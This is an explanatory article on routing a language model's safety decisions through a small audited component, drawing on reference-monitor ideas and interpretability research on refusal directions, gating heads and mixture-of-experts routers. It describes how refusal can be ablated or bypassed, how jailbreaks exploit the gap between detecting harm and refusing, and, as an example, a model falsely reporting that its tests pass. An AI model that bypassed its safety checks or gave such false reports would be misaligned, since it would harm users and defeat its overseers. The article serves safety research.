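# Can a large AI model be made to route its safety decisions through a small audited component?

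## What would it mean for a model's safety decisions to pass through one small part?

Routing safety decisions through an audited component is a proposed way of building AI models in which every safety-relevant decision passes through one small part that people have examined. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots and coding agents, contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training adjusts them all together. Nobody reserves a group of weights for refusing dangerous requests, so the computation behind a refusal is mixed in with everything else the model does. If the proposal worked, an auditor could inspect how the model handles harm by studying the small part and leaving most of the rest alone.

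A safety-relevant decision is a choice by the model that could cause or prevent harm. For example, when a user asks how to make a nerve agent, the model can refuse or answer. A model working as an agent, with access to tools such as a command line, can delete a company's backups or leave them in place. A model that could not get a program to pass its tests can report the failure or write that everything works. A checkpoint would have to handle these cases differently. The model issues a deletion as a discrete command, which other software can stop, but a false report looks like any other sentence, and a reader has to know what happened to recognise it.

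It is easy to confuse three claims about an audited component. The first is that it influences the decision, the second is that the model cannot make the decision without it, and the third is that people can audit it, which means working out what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. A part can be perfectly readable and still have no effect on anything, or be unavoidable but far too complicated to read.

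### How information moves through a transformer

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may have tens of thousands of entries in a large model. The vector goes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block has attention heads that work in parallel and copy information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The feed-forward block processes each position separately. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses those scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

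What matters here is how the blocks pass on their results. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer as two additions:

x′ = x + Attention(x), then x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′)

Both blocks read the vector, compute something and add the result back. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that information written by one layer persists until another layer deletes it, so any layer can read what any earlier layer wrote. A single attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of the stream, so two parts of the model can communicate through dimensions that a third part never reads or writes.

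A very small model makes the consequence visible. Take two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward blocks, hold fixed which positions the heads attend to, and multiply everything out:

output = xU + xH₁U + xH₂U + xH₁H₂U

Here x is the embedded token, H₁ and H₂ are the heads, and U is the unembedding. If H₁ is the audited component, two of the four terms contain it. The other two carry information from input to output without passing through H₁. One of these is the direct path xU, which skips every layer.

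With n blocks there are 2ⁿ such paths, and half of them avoid any given block. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) tested the effect of removing blocks from image classifiers. The researchers trained a network with 54 residual blocks and then deleted blocks one at a time, without retraining. Performance barely changed, apart from a modest loss at the few blocks that shrink the image. A conventional 15-layer network, in which data has only one path, fell to chance when it lost any layer. The experiment shows that a residual network tends not to produce an indispensable block by accident, but it leaves open whether engineers could build one on purpose, and classifying images is very different from refusing a request. Some newer designs loosen the structure further. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes models in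 which a later block learns which earlier outputs to read and can select any of them directly.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel through which components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. If a component replaced the whole stream at some layer, and at every position in the text, all information from earlier layers would have to pass through it. Information can bypass a component that only adds to the stream. It can also bypass one that replaces the stream only at the latest token, because heads in later layers can still read from earlier positions.

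### The reference monitor

Computer security faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to subvert the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, it had to run every time, and it had to be small enough for analysis and testing "the completeness of which can be assured". Anderson added that a proof of security would have to show that nobody could circumvent it. Security engineers later introduced the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware and software whose failure could break a system's security,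 and they try to keep it small so that it too can be thoroughly analysed and tested.

Anderson applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer then on the market. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitoring. But the check did not always run, because it was suspended for most of the operating system, GCOS III, even during work on a user's behalf. If GCOS III itself counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and nobody could test it completely. More generally, any program exempt from checking counts as part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. Anderson was also sceptical of "tiger teams", groups hired to break into a system. They can reveal flaws, but their failure to break in doesn't show whether the system is secure.

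The control catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, repeats these requirements almost word for word (reproduced in csf.tools' *AC-25*). NIST's *general reference monitor concept* extends them to "any mechanism that enforces a constraint". A safety component in a neural network is such a mechanism, and each requirement has a counterpart in the network.

The component is always invoked only if it runs at every token where the model could make the decision, in every language and format. Running it only at the start of a response isn't enough, because a model can open with a refusal and give the dangerous instructions four sentences later. In a mixture-of-experts model, which runs only a few of its alternative blocks for each token, a component can be present in the weights but not run.

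The component can be bypassed if information can reach the output by another path and determine the decision. An ordinary transformer has such paths by default, for the reasons above. To prevent a bypass, a designer has to cut those paths, overwrite the residual stream, or somehow keep the relevant information out of every part of the model except the audited one.

Both training and user input offer ways to tamper with the component. Later training can change its weights. Freezing them does not fully protect the component, because training can also change the rest of the model, so that the activations (the numbers a network computes on a given input) reaching the component no longer mean what they meant when people audited it. Users can influence the component too, because its input derives from text they supply. A safety rule written into the prompt is an extreme case. *Ring-0 by Default*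 (2026), which treats AI agents as a kind of operating system, points out that the rule and the untrusted text it is meant to govern arrive together as one input, so the text can override the rule.

Size seems the hardest requirement to carry over. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) uses "small enough" to mean capable of being proved correct. A linear classifier with a few thousand weights is small in the relevant sense only if people can rely on its input without auditing the layers that produce it. Those layers have billions of weights, and if they fail to represent a disguised request as harmful, the classifier will pass it. By the logic of the trusted computing base, they are therefore part of the security apparatus too. An operating system has the advantage that a request to open a file is a definite event that hardware can intercept, whereas no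 instruction in a neural network marks its decision to help with a crime.

### Influence, sufficiency and necessity

Researchers mostly find out what a part of a network does by reading it or interfering with it. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads a property from the activations, such as whether a request is harmful. An accurate probe shows that the information is there, but not whether the model uses it. A gate's output, by contrast, determines whether, or how strongly, other parts of the network run.

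Ablation means switching a part off to see what changes. The usual method is to set the part's output to zero. Zero has no special meaning in the network, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, and some researchers instead substitute the part's average output or its output on a different input. An interchange, or activation patching, is more selective. Researchers run the model on one input, save a part's activation, and insert it while the model processes a second input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Ablating a part could disturb anything it handles, including the information that the text is in English, while swapping activations between these two prompts isolates the information about the landmark.

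Such experiments test two different properties. A part is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting its activation produces the behaviour where it would not otherwise occur, and necessary if removing its normal activation makes the behaviour disappear. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other. It also matters where one measures the effect. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) tests both properties by measuring changes in a probe's reading, so it makes no causal claim about the words the model would produce.

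*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a construction that readers can check by hand. Two parts, A and B, each output a number, and the model refuses if the sum is positive and complies if it is negative.

| | A | B | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +1 | +1 | +2 | refuses |
| Harmless request | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | complies |
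| Harmless request, A's value from the harmful one | +1 | −0.5 | +0.5 | refuses |
| Harmless request, A removed | – | −0.5 | −0.5 | complies |
| Harmful request, A removed | – | +1 | +1 | refuses |

The interchange shows that A can produce a refusal by itself, but removing A changes neither decision, so the interchange alone doesn't establish that refusals run through A. Interchange measures the difference between a part's values on two inputs, while ablation measures its level on one of them. Khemais proves that, in general, neither quantity bounds the other.

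Suppose A is the audited component, and someone finds a wording of the harmful request that leaves A at +1 but pushes B to −1.5. The sum is −0.5, so the model complies, and an audit of A would find nothing wrong because A detected the harm correctly.

The arithmetic also indicates that permission to comply has to depend on the component, while refusal does not. A refusal caused by B alone may make the model less useful but lets nothing dangerous out, whereas if B alone can cause compliance, the component can be bypassed. Heimersheim and Nanda's comparison with logic gates applies here. Either of two parts is enough in an OR gate, while an AND gate needs both. An audited component works as a reference monitor only if it is part of an AND gate, so that harmful output requires its permission as well as whatever else produces the output.

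Real language models contain much OR-like redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another compensates. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same tendency across model families and sizes, though the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Redundant parts are easy to miss when researchers remove parts one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 heads. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one barely picked out the backups, with an AUROC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. After the researchers removed the three primary heads, the AUROC rose to 0.94.

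The mechanism behind this apparent repair is disputed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that it reflects heads that already counteract the primary ones in the intact model, while Khemais obtains the same pattern from redundancy, without any repair. On any of these accounts, deleting one part and watching what happens is a poor guide to what the remaining parts could do, which is a practical difficulty for an audited component.

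### Where the component can sit

A probe only reads activations, so it doesn't change the output on its own. It becomes a gate when engineers connect it to a switch that halts the output. Every token must then pass the probe's check, so the check always runs. But information about the harm can still reach the output in a form, or through a part of the stream, that the probe does not read.

A component in the forward path passes its output to later layers, so it takes part in the computation. The model can still bypass the component if its output is added to the residual stream, like any other block's, because information can reach later layers by other paths. Replacing the stream with the component's output removes those paths, but then everything the model needs for ordinary work must also pass through the component, and a component wide enough for that may be too large to audit.

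The component can also sit outside the model, as a separate program or a smaller model that checks requests, answers or tool commands. *Ring-0 by Default* argues that monitors for agents must be outside the model, but that this is not enough. The check must cover every path to an effect, and a monitor that is itself a language model still receives text that the agent controls. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify an outside checkpoint for actions such as money transfers. In each of their 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same permission at once, and exactly one succeeded. They note that a decision to allow an action does not show that the action depended on the decision. Whether there is another route to the bank depends on how the system is installed. *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out that if an unobserved bypass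 exists, records of the normal route look the same whether the system behaved safely or used the bypass.

A component outside the model works best for controlling the deletion of backups, because the command has to go through an interface that engineers control and can make the only one. It works worst for catching the false test report, because an outside checker sees a claim of success and has nothing to check it against unless it also has the test logs. The model's activations may contain a trace of the failure, which is a reason to put a component inside the model even though there are many ways around it.

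## Do trained models already decide refusals in a few places?

A standard transformer doesn't have to route refusal decisions through a single component, but training might still concentrate them in one. Auditors could then study that existing component instead of building a new one. Researchers have looked for this concentration mostly in dense models, which use all their weights on every token.

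### One direction in the residual stream

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, made the idea look plausible. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless instructions. A chat model's prompt ends with a few fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. At each of those tokens, and at each layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream over both sets of instructions and subtracted:

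r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This gave the researchers many candidate vectors per model, and they kept the one that worked best on separate validation prompts, r. Removing the residual stream's component along r stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding r made them refuse harmless ones. For example, with r added, Gemma 7B responded to a question about the benefits of yoga by saying that yoga could be dangerous. On the prompts tested, the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

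The refusal direction is a pattern in the shared residual stream, not a component of the model. To remove it, the researchers had to intervene at every layer and every token. Their result shows that the refusal signal has a simple form, but it doesn't show which parts of the model compute that signal.

The claim that a single direction mediates refusal has also needed qualifying. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that cones of directions can mediate refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering refusals for reasons such as safety, missing information and abilities the model lacks. The directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Adding any of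 them had nearly the same effect: the model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Removing them had more distinct effects. Without the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Apparently, several mechanisms can produce refusal through a shared pathway, and experiments that only add directions will not reveal them.

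### Detecting harm and deciding to refuse

Chat models refuse most harmful instructions and accept most harmless ones, so the difference Arditi measured between the two sets could reflect either harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining harmful instructions that models accepted and harmless ones they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few tokens later, they clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. The activations for an accepted harmful instruction therefore resembled those for other harmful instructions at the earlier token and those for other accepted instructions at the later one.

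To test whether the two signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues added a question after harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A commenter on the LessWrong post about the work objected that the researchers were counting "No" as a refusal, although a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" is a functional label, and that the direction may produce only the words of a refusal rather than a general decision to decline.

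A second reason for caution is that some of what looks like a representation of harm could come from harmful and harmless prompts ending differently. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the readings depended largely on which token that was. The choice of final token doesn't account for the result of the experiment with "Certainly" and "No", but anyone who builds a probe at that position should control for it.

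A model can detect harm and still comply, so an auditor who verified only the detection would not know what the model will do. Attacks on refusal often exploit this gap. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) and *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) all describe models that comply while their activations still register harm. Zhao and colleagues used that remaining signal to build a detector that caught 75% of one class of disguised requests in the model Qwen2, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag harmful content. *HARC* (2026) describes further training that ties the harmfulness and refusal directions together. In a model without that training, the part worth auditing would be whatever turns detection into a decision to refuse or comply.

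### Searching for the step in between

Frank (2026) looked for that part in *How Alignment Routes* and calls its job policy routing. An earlier study by Frank had shown that detecting a sensitive question does not by itself determine how a model answers it. Four models received politically sensitive questions in Chinese, and in each model a linear probe could identify a sensitive question with 94 to 99% accuracy. Yet Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its answers, while GLM-4-9B answered accurately in 88%.

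The new experiments use pairs of prompts that differ mainly in the sensitive content. One prompt is "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and its control is the same question about the Berlin Wall. A second set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of similar structure. Most of the main results come from 120 pairs per model. Frank combined four methods.

Output attribution calculates how much each attention head's addition to the residual stream, by itself, raises the scores of refusal words over those of an ordinary answer. Directional intervention weakens the detection signal inside one head and checks whether an ordinary answer becomes more likely. The other two are interchange between the two prompts of a pair and knockout, which ablates a head and measures what later heads then contribute.

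For interchange, Frank first lets the model answer the control prompt. Let L(p) be how improbable the model finds that same answer after prompt p, measured as the average negative log-probability per token. After the sensitive prompt s the answer is less probable than after the control c, which leaves a gap, L(s) − L(c). For a head h:

necessity = [L(s) − L(s, with h taken from c)] ÷ gap

sufficiency = [L(c, with h taken from s) − L(c)] ÷ gap

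Necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when the head behaves as if the prompt were harmless, and sufficiency is the share that appears when the head alone behaves as if the prompt were sensitive. A head with both is a candidate trigger, which Frank calls a gate. Amplifiers are heads in later layers that strengthen the signal.

| Model | Layer of the gate | Necessity | Sufficiency | Later heads weakened by knocking out the gate |
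|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The sequence is similar in all three models. In Qwen3-8B, the detection signal forms at layers 15 and 16. The gate, one layer later, attends to the politically sensitive words, or to punctuation in the harmless control prompt. The amplifiers, mainly in layers 22 and 23, attend mostly to formatting tokens, so they seem to strengthen a signal already in the residual stream rather than take information directly from the question.

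The effects are real but small. For Qwen, Frank compared the gate's combined necessity and sufficiency with 10,000 randomised versions of the data, and none matched it. But about 99% of the gap remains after the swap. The political questions are also an odd test of refusal, because Qwen mostly answers them. An automated count found 9 outright refusals in 120, while two human raters counted 22 and 44.

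The knockouts also show that the later heads depend only partly on the gate. In a preliminary check on 20 pairs, removing the Qwen gate weakened the later heads by 10.5% on average, compared with 3.9% for ten random heads at similar depths. In each of the three models, one later head pushed harder toward refusal after the gate was removed. In Phi-4-mini, it was the head Frank identifies as the top amplifier. This could be the kind of compensation that makes ablation hard to interpret elsewhere, though Frank doesn't test for it.

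### Why output attribution missed the gate

Output attribution takes little compute because it covers every head in one pass, so an auditor might well start with it. In Qwen3-8B, it ranked the gate 149th of 1,152 heads on an initial 24 pairs and 292nd on the full 120. The gate's direct contribution to the output was below 1%.

The two-head model from the previous section, whose output was xU + xH₁U + xH₂U + xH₁H₂U, explains this. Attribution credits H₁ only with xH₁U, the part of its signal that goes straight to the output. If H₁ is a gate, most of its influence is in xH₁H₂U, where H₂ reads H₁'s signal and produces its own output. Attribution credits that term to H₂, so it finds the later heads that produce the refusal but misses the earlier head that triggers them.

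In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) found that gradient-based scores, which estimate the effect of a very small change, similarly missed four single neurons, including one that switches a model's answers from English to Chinese and one that makes it multiply instead of add. Comparing activations on contrasting prompts recovered all four.

Frank's search was not exhaustive either. Interchange takes a lot of compute, so in Qwen the search covered only the ten heads that directional intervention had ranked highest. The gate ranked sixth. A stronger trigger could exist among the 1,142 heads not tested with interchange.

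### What the models then wrote

All of these figures describe quantities inside the model or the probability of a fixed answer. Frank also had Phi-4-mini write responses to harmful requests. In a first, automatically scored run with 30 responses per condition, the model refused all 30 times, both intact and with the gate ablated. Ablating a group of heads in the gate's layer reduced refusals to 28, and an intervention on 26 heads in several layers reduced them to 18.

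A follow-up with human raters, who did not know which condition they were scoring, gave the same result. The model refused 33 of 33 times when intact and 32 of 33 times without the gate. Intervening on ten heads in different layers reduced refusals to 8, and intervening on 26 heads reduced them to 14. With so few responses, the 95% interval allows for a drop of up to 15 percentage points without the gate, so the gate could matter somewhat more than this suggests, but the model can clearly refuse without it. In Gemma-2-2B, intervening on all the identified heads only reduced refusals from 30 of 30 to 29.

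An earlier abstract of *How Alignment Routes* made stronger claims, calling the gate "causally necessary" and reporting "the same motif in twelve models from six labs". The latest version describes the gate as an upstream trigger rather than a self-contained refusal mechanism, and separates the three models above from the other nine, which have between 3 and 72 billion weights.

In those nine models, Frank ran the first three methods but no knockouts, and did not check whether ablating the selected heads changed what the models wrote. Each model has at least one head with measurable necessity, between 1.0 and 4.7%. This is evidence only that some influence is localised. The selection rule added necessity and sufficiency together, so a head could be selected even if it couldn't trigger anything, and the one listed for Llama-3.3-70B has slightly negative sufficiency. The head selected in Qwen2.5-72B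 is in the last layer, so it has no later heads to trigger and can't be a gate in the sense used for Qwen3-8B.

The locations vary from model to model. In all four pairs of smaller and larger models that Frank compared, the selected head was relatively deeper in the larger one. For example, it was 47% of the way through Qwen3-8B and 88% of the way through Qwen3-32B. An auditor would have to repeat the search for every new model.

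### Counting the parts

One study seems to have found a single attention head that matters a great deal to refusals, but the size of the effect depended on how the researchers altered the head. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) made one of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7b-chat attend equally to all earlier tokens, and the attack success rate rose by about 0.6 on two sets of harmful requests. The head still wrote to the residual stream, but it wrote an average of the whole prompt. When they instead scaled a head's output down to almost nothing, even the top-ranked head changed the success rate by only 0.01. The two methods also produced almost entirely different rankings of the heads.

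Zhou and colleagues think the head extracts crucial information from the prompt, but that shrinking its output has little effect because other parts of the model do the same job. Alternatively, the altered head may pass misleading information to later layers, so that altering it can do damage even though the model doesn't need it. Frank's knockout, which removes a head's output, is closer to the scaling test, and it also showed that a model can work without any one head.

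Other searches find groups of heads. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked heads by how strongly their output projected onto the refusal direction and removed the highest-ranked ones. The "few" in the title means dozens, and their main example removes 50. They regard this concentration as a weakness, and their remedy is the opposite of routing safety through an audited component. They switched off random heads during training, which spread safety over more of the network, and the resulting models resisted attacks better. Concentrating safety makes it easier both to audit and to attack, so it helps only if someone also protects the part of the network where safety is concentrated.

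The count is higher still for individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, compared three models before and after safety training and looked for the neurons whose activations had changed most. Copying the activations of about 20,000 of them from the safety-trained version into the earlier one, token by token, restored over 90% of the gain in safety. Random neurons had no such effect. These 20,000 are 3 to 6% of all the neurons in the models, a sparse set but not a small component. They also overlapped heavily with the neurons most important for helpfulness, though the shared neurons had different patterns of activity for each. And the safety training in this experiment could only rescale activations in the feed-forward blocks, so the changes it made had to appear there.

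Any of these counts may miss backup parts like those in GPT-2 small. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) therefore repeats its whole search procedure to expose such backups in ten models that handle both images and text.

Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, asked which blocks write the refusal direction into the stream in four models with 2 to 24 billion weights. They started with all the blocks before the layer where the direction is strongest, then dropped blocks from the intervention one at a time for as long as its effect held up. This left 10 to 13 whole attention and feed-forward blocks per model, or 28 to 48% of the candidates. Intervening on these alone achieved 88 to 101% of the effect of intervening on the stream itself. Intervening on the remaining blocks achieved almost nothing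 in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4-mini, but 18% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 35% in Qwen3-4B, so other blocks also carry part of the signal in those two models.

Frank describes routing as "sparse without being pointlike". To cover the natural mechanism, an auditor would have to examine a dozen whole blocks, along with the layers that supply them with a representation of harm. Together these make up a substantial part of the model, and the blocks also serve other functions.

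The mechanism also fails in the wrong direction for a checkpoint. A reference monitor should keep the answer blocked if it breaks or receives no input. These researchers found a signal that pushes the model toward refusing, so the model answers when the signal is weak or missing. Security engineers would call this failing open, like an electric lock that releases when the power goes out. Concentrating the signal in one head would make it easier to inspect, but it would still fail open.

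## Do mixture-of-experts routers make safety decisions?

Researchers had to search dense models for a refusal mechanism that nobody had designed, but a mixture-of-experts model has small switches built in. Each layer has a router that picks which experts process each token. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with about 20 billion weights, the routers of all 24 layers together have roughly 2.2 million weights. If harmful requests went to one set of experts and harmless requests to another, an auditor could learn a lot about refusals from the routers alone.

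Many of the largest open models now use this design because it lets a model store far more weights than it uses on any one token. The largest version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them per token (DeepSeek, 2026).

### How a layer routes a token

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward block of a transformer with N alternative blocks, the experts, and a router. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give the usual equations. The router is a matrix W that turns the token's vector x into one score per expert, s = Wx. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

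gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s_N)]

The layer runs only the k experts with the largest weights (top-k selection) and computes a weighted sum of their outputs:

y = sum of gᵢEᵢ(x) over the selected experts

It adds y to the residual stream, so the next block receives x + y.

As an example, take four experts, k = 2, and a token whose vector has just two entries, x = (2, 1).

| Expert | Row of W | Score | Weight | Selected | Output |
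|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.644 | yes | (1, 0) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.237 | yes | (0, 2) |
| C | (1, −2) | 0 | 0.087 | no | – |
| D | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0.032 | no | – |

The weighted sum is y = 0.644 × (1, 0) + 0.237 × (0, 2) = (0.644, 0.474), and the stream becomes (2.644, 1.474). C and D never run, which saves computation. Some models apply the softmax only to the selected scores, which would give A and B weights of 0.731 and 0.269.

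Real layers have more experts. Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model from Mistral, has 8 per layer and runs 2 of them for each token. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 has 256 per layer and Kimi K2 has 384, and both run 8 for each token. Each layer has its own router, so a token goes through dozens of separate selections.

### Load balancing

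Without some correction, a router tends to settle on a few favourites. An expert that gets more tokens also gets more training, so it improves, and the router selects it even more often while the others go to waste. Uneven use is slow as well, because engineers usually spread the experts over many chips and the busiest one holds up the rest. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, describe the standard remedy, an extra term in the training loss:

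load-balancing loss = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_NP_N)

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average weight the router gives it. With four experts and one selection per token, an even split gives 4 × 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1. Sending every token to one expert with full weight gives 4.

Load-balancing loss makes it less likely that a safety expert will emerge by itself. Harmful requests are a small part of the training text, so an expert that handled nothing else would go unused most of the time, which would raise the loss. Training can lower it by sending other tokens to that expert or by spreading the harmful ones across experts.

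How strongly the term discourages specialisation depends on which tokens it averages over. Qiu and colleagues point out that most training software computed it within small batches of only a few documents. If a batch contained only computer code, the router had to spread that code over every expert. When the researchers averaged over the whole training batch instead, some experts handled more than 20% of the tokens in mathematical text, while none had passed 15% before. The models also performed better.

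Newer models have further relaxed the pressure to use experts evenly. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3 averages expert use over the whole batch, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL drop the loss term and adjust a bias on each expert's score. DeepSeek-V4 uses biases plus a loss term with a weight of just 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single document. Experts in these models can specialise by subject, but an expert is still unlikely to go almost unused, because its bias keeps rising until more tokens reach it.

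### What an expert specialises in

Training doesn't reliably give modular networks the division of labour their designers intended. Researchers have disagreed for years about what the experts in language models do. Some found experts that specialise in subjects such as biology or code, while others found only experts that specialise in particular words or bits of syntax.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) give auditors the most reason for hope. They trained probes for 58 concepts on 12 models and found that single neurons inside experts matched single concepts more cleanly than neurons in dense models did. The match was better in models that run a smaller fraction of their experts. Among the mixture-of-experts models, it was worst in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts. They then labelled hundreds of whole experts automatically and concluded that experts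 do narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language.

Lasy and colleagues found that experts specialize less neatly. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits activations into many features, ideally ones people can name. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted its selection and grouped them by meaning. The features would fall into one group if the expert handled a single subject, and into about 17 if they were assigned at random. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, a small open model. They suggest this is partly because unrelated jobs rarely come up at the same time, so they interfere less when they share an expert. Load balancing over small batches would also lead experts to mix subjects.

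A study of individual neurons partly explains both results. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the neurons that contributed most to text on subjects such as medicine, mathematics and code. Two samples on the same subject shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15 to 24% for samples on different subjects. The neurons for a subject clustered in certain experts, and the routers tended to send text on that subject to those experts, but the same experts also held neurons for other subjects. A safety expert of this kind would also process text unrelated to safety, and an auditor would have to separate that function from its safety function.

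### Topic or refusal?

A router could treat a request to break into a database differently from a request for a cake recipe because the subject is different or because the model will refuse it. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two effects using two measures. The first, overlap, counts how many of the eight most heavily used experts in a layer are the same in two runs of a model, averaged over layers. The second, Jensen–Shannon divergence, compares the full sets of router weights and is 0 if they are identical.

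Their first test gave the model the same harmful request with two replies to process, a refusal and a compliant answer. For comparison, they measured refusals of two different harmful requests.

| Model | Overlap, refusal and compliance with the same request | Overlap, refusals of different requests |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 7.92 | 5.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 7.18 | 6.71 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7.84 | 5.79 |

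Changing the reply barely altered the routing, and changing the request altered it more. In Qwen3 the gap in overlap is small, but divergence separates the two conditions far more clearly, at 0.01 when the reply changed and 0.35 when the request changed. The test is limited because the researchers supplied the replies, so the routing could still be different when the model itself decides whether to refuse.

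The second test partly addresses this because it looks at the prompt. Zhang and colleagues put a fixed passage in front of harmless coding and translation requests to make the model refuse them. The overlap between the requests with and without the passage was still 7.04 for coding and 7.68 for translation. The overlap between a coding request and a translation request that both carried the passage was only 2.93.

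The third test compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites on the same subject, such as asking how to protect a government database instead of how to hack into it. The divergence between the two versions was 0.10, against 0.23 to 0.24 for random pairs of requests. This is over 40% of the effect of changing the subject, so routing does seem to depend partly on intent. However, the test used only seven pairs, and some of the rewrites changed more than the intent.

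On this evidence, routing depends mostly on the topic of the request. Zhang and colleagues infer that the router determines which experts process a request, and that refusal may arise inside those experts. But all three tests average over layers, so they could miss one or two layers where the router does make the safety decision.

### The search for safety experts

Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, took 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts and counted how often each expert ranked first in its layer over the last five tokens. In gpt-oss and OLMoE, most experts ranked first about equally often on both sets, but a few did so clearly more often on one set than on the other. Mixtral had no such clear outliers.

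They summarised the pattern as an entropy, which is low if a few experts account for most of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts and high if many experts share it. These are the figures without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message:

| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Weights per expert | Entropy, first-ranked expert | Entropy, all selected experts |
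|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 24.9 million | 1.42 | 2.20 |
| OLMoE | 64 | 8 | 6.3 million | 1.66 | 2.80 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 176 million | 3.17 | 3.15 |

Marbut and colleagues attribute Mixtral's high entropy to its few, large experts, each of which has to do many different jobs. This explanation fits Herbst and colleagues' findings, but three models are too few to establish it. If only the number and size of experts mattered, OLMoE should have the lowest entropy of the three, but gpt-oss does.

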